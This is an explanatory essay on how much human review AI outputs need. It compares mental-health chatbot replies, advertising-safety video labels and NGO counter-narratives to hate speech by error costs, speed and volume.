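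AI companies face the same question with private conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detected a ChatGPT user planning to harm someone else, a small trained team reviewed the conversation. That team could ban the account, and the company might refer an imminent threat to the police. At that time it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy. That exception is understandable, since a police visit can itself do harm. Escalating a private conversation also intrudes on the user's privacy in a way that reviewing an unpublished draft doesn't, because a stranger reads something the user thought only a machine would see.

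### Three uses compared

The considerations lead to quite different arrangements for a chatbot's mental-health reply, a label that keeps advertisements away from unsuitable videos, and a counter-narrative.

| | Mental-health reply | Advertising-safety label | Counter-narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false accept | Advice that contributes to a death | An advertisement beside an unsuitable video | An insult in an NGO's name |
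| Can anyone undo it? | Often not, and nobody may notice | Largely, by correcting the label | Partly, by deleting the reply |
| False reject | A person in distress gets no useful answer | A harmless video loses an advertisement | The model writes another draft |
| Time available | Seconds in a live chat | Usually minutes or more | Usually hours |
| Volume | High | Very high | Low |
| Who should decide | Software, with people taking over risky conversations | Software, with human audits | An NGO operator |

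A wrong mental-health reply can do enough harm to justify having a clinician approve every reply, but a public chatbot sends too many replies, too quickly, for that to be possible. The realistic choice is to check every reply automatically, with a threshold strict enough to stop most harmful replies even if it also stops many good ones. Since a bare refusal can hurt, the system should replace a blocked reply with a supportive message that clinicians have written in advance and that tells the user how to reach a person. It should also bring in a trained human quickly when there are signs of serious risk.

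Clinicians would then spend their time writing the rules and auditing samples, but they would first have to settle contested points, given how much the three psychiatrists disagreed. The organisation also cannot assume that a conversation becomes safe when a human takes over. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. By contrast, a clinic that answers patients' messages within a day has a small volume and hours to reply, so a clinician can and should read every draft before it goes out.

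The advertising label is the best candidate for automation. Advertisers set the policy in advance, the questions are narrow, and most mistakes lead to lost money or embarrassment. Automation also spares reviewers a stream of videos about death and war. The models in the brand-safety test raised more false alarms than professionals did but cost a fraction as much, and many advertisers would accept that trade-off.

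Children's content deserves more caution. Levi and colleagues point out that the law sometimes forbids companies such as alcohol brands from targeting children, so an advertiser could break the law if a video is wrongly labelled as suitable. A stricter threshold and more human checks make sense for those advertisers. False alarms matter more if a platform also uses the labels to stop people earning money from their videos. If the platform does this because it decides a video breaks its terms, the person who posted the video has a right to appeal under the DSA.

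An operator has time to read every counter-narrative reply and good reason to do so, because the reply appears in public under the NGO's name and may depend on local knowledge or a historical claim that a filter can't check. The 2021 project's researchers argued that the model should only suggest replies and a person should always make the final decision. A lenient automated filter can still remove clearly unusable drafts, and the operator's daily hours should stay within roughly the 2021 limit.

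If the NGO wants the same replies only as training data, an automated filter with expert checks on a random sample may be enough, provided that someone also watches for the generic replies that filters tend to select. Nobody targeted by hate speech will read the replies directly, and the NGO can delete bad examples before training begins. Once a model trained on that data starts drafting replies for publication, an operator again needs to read each one.
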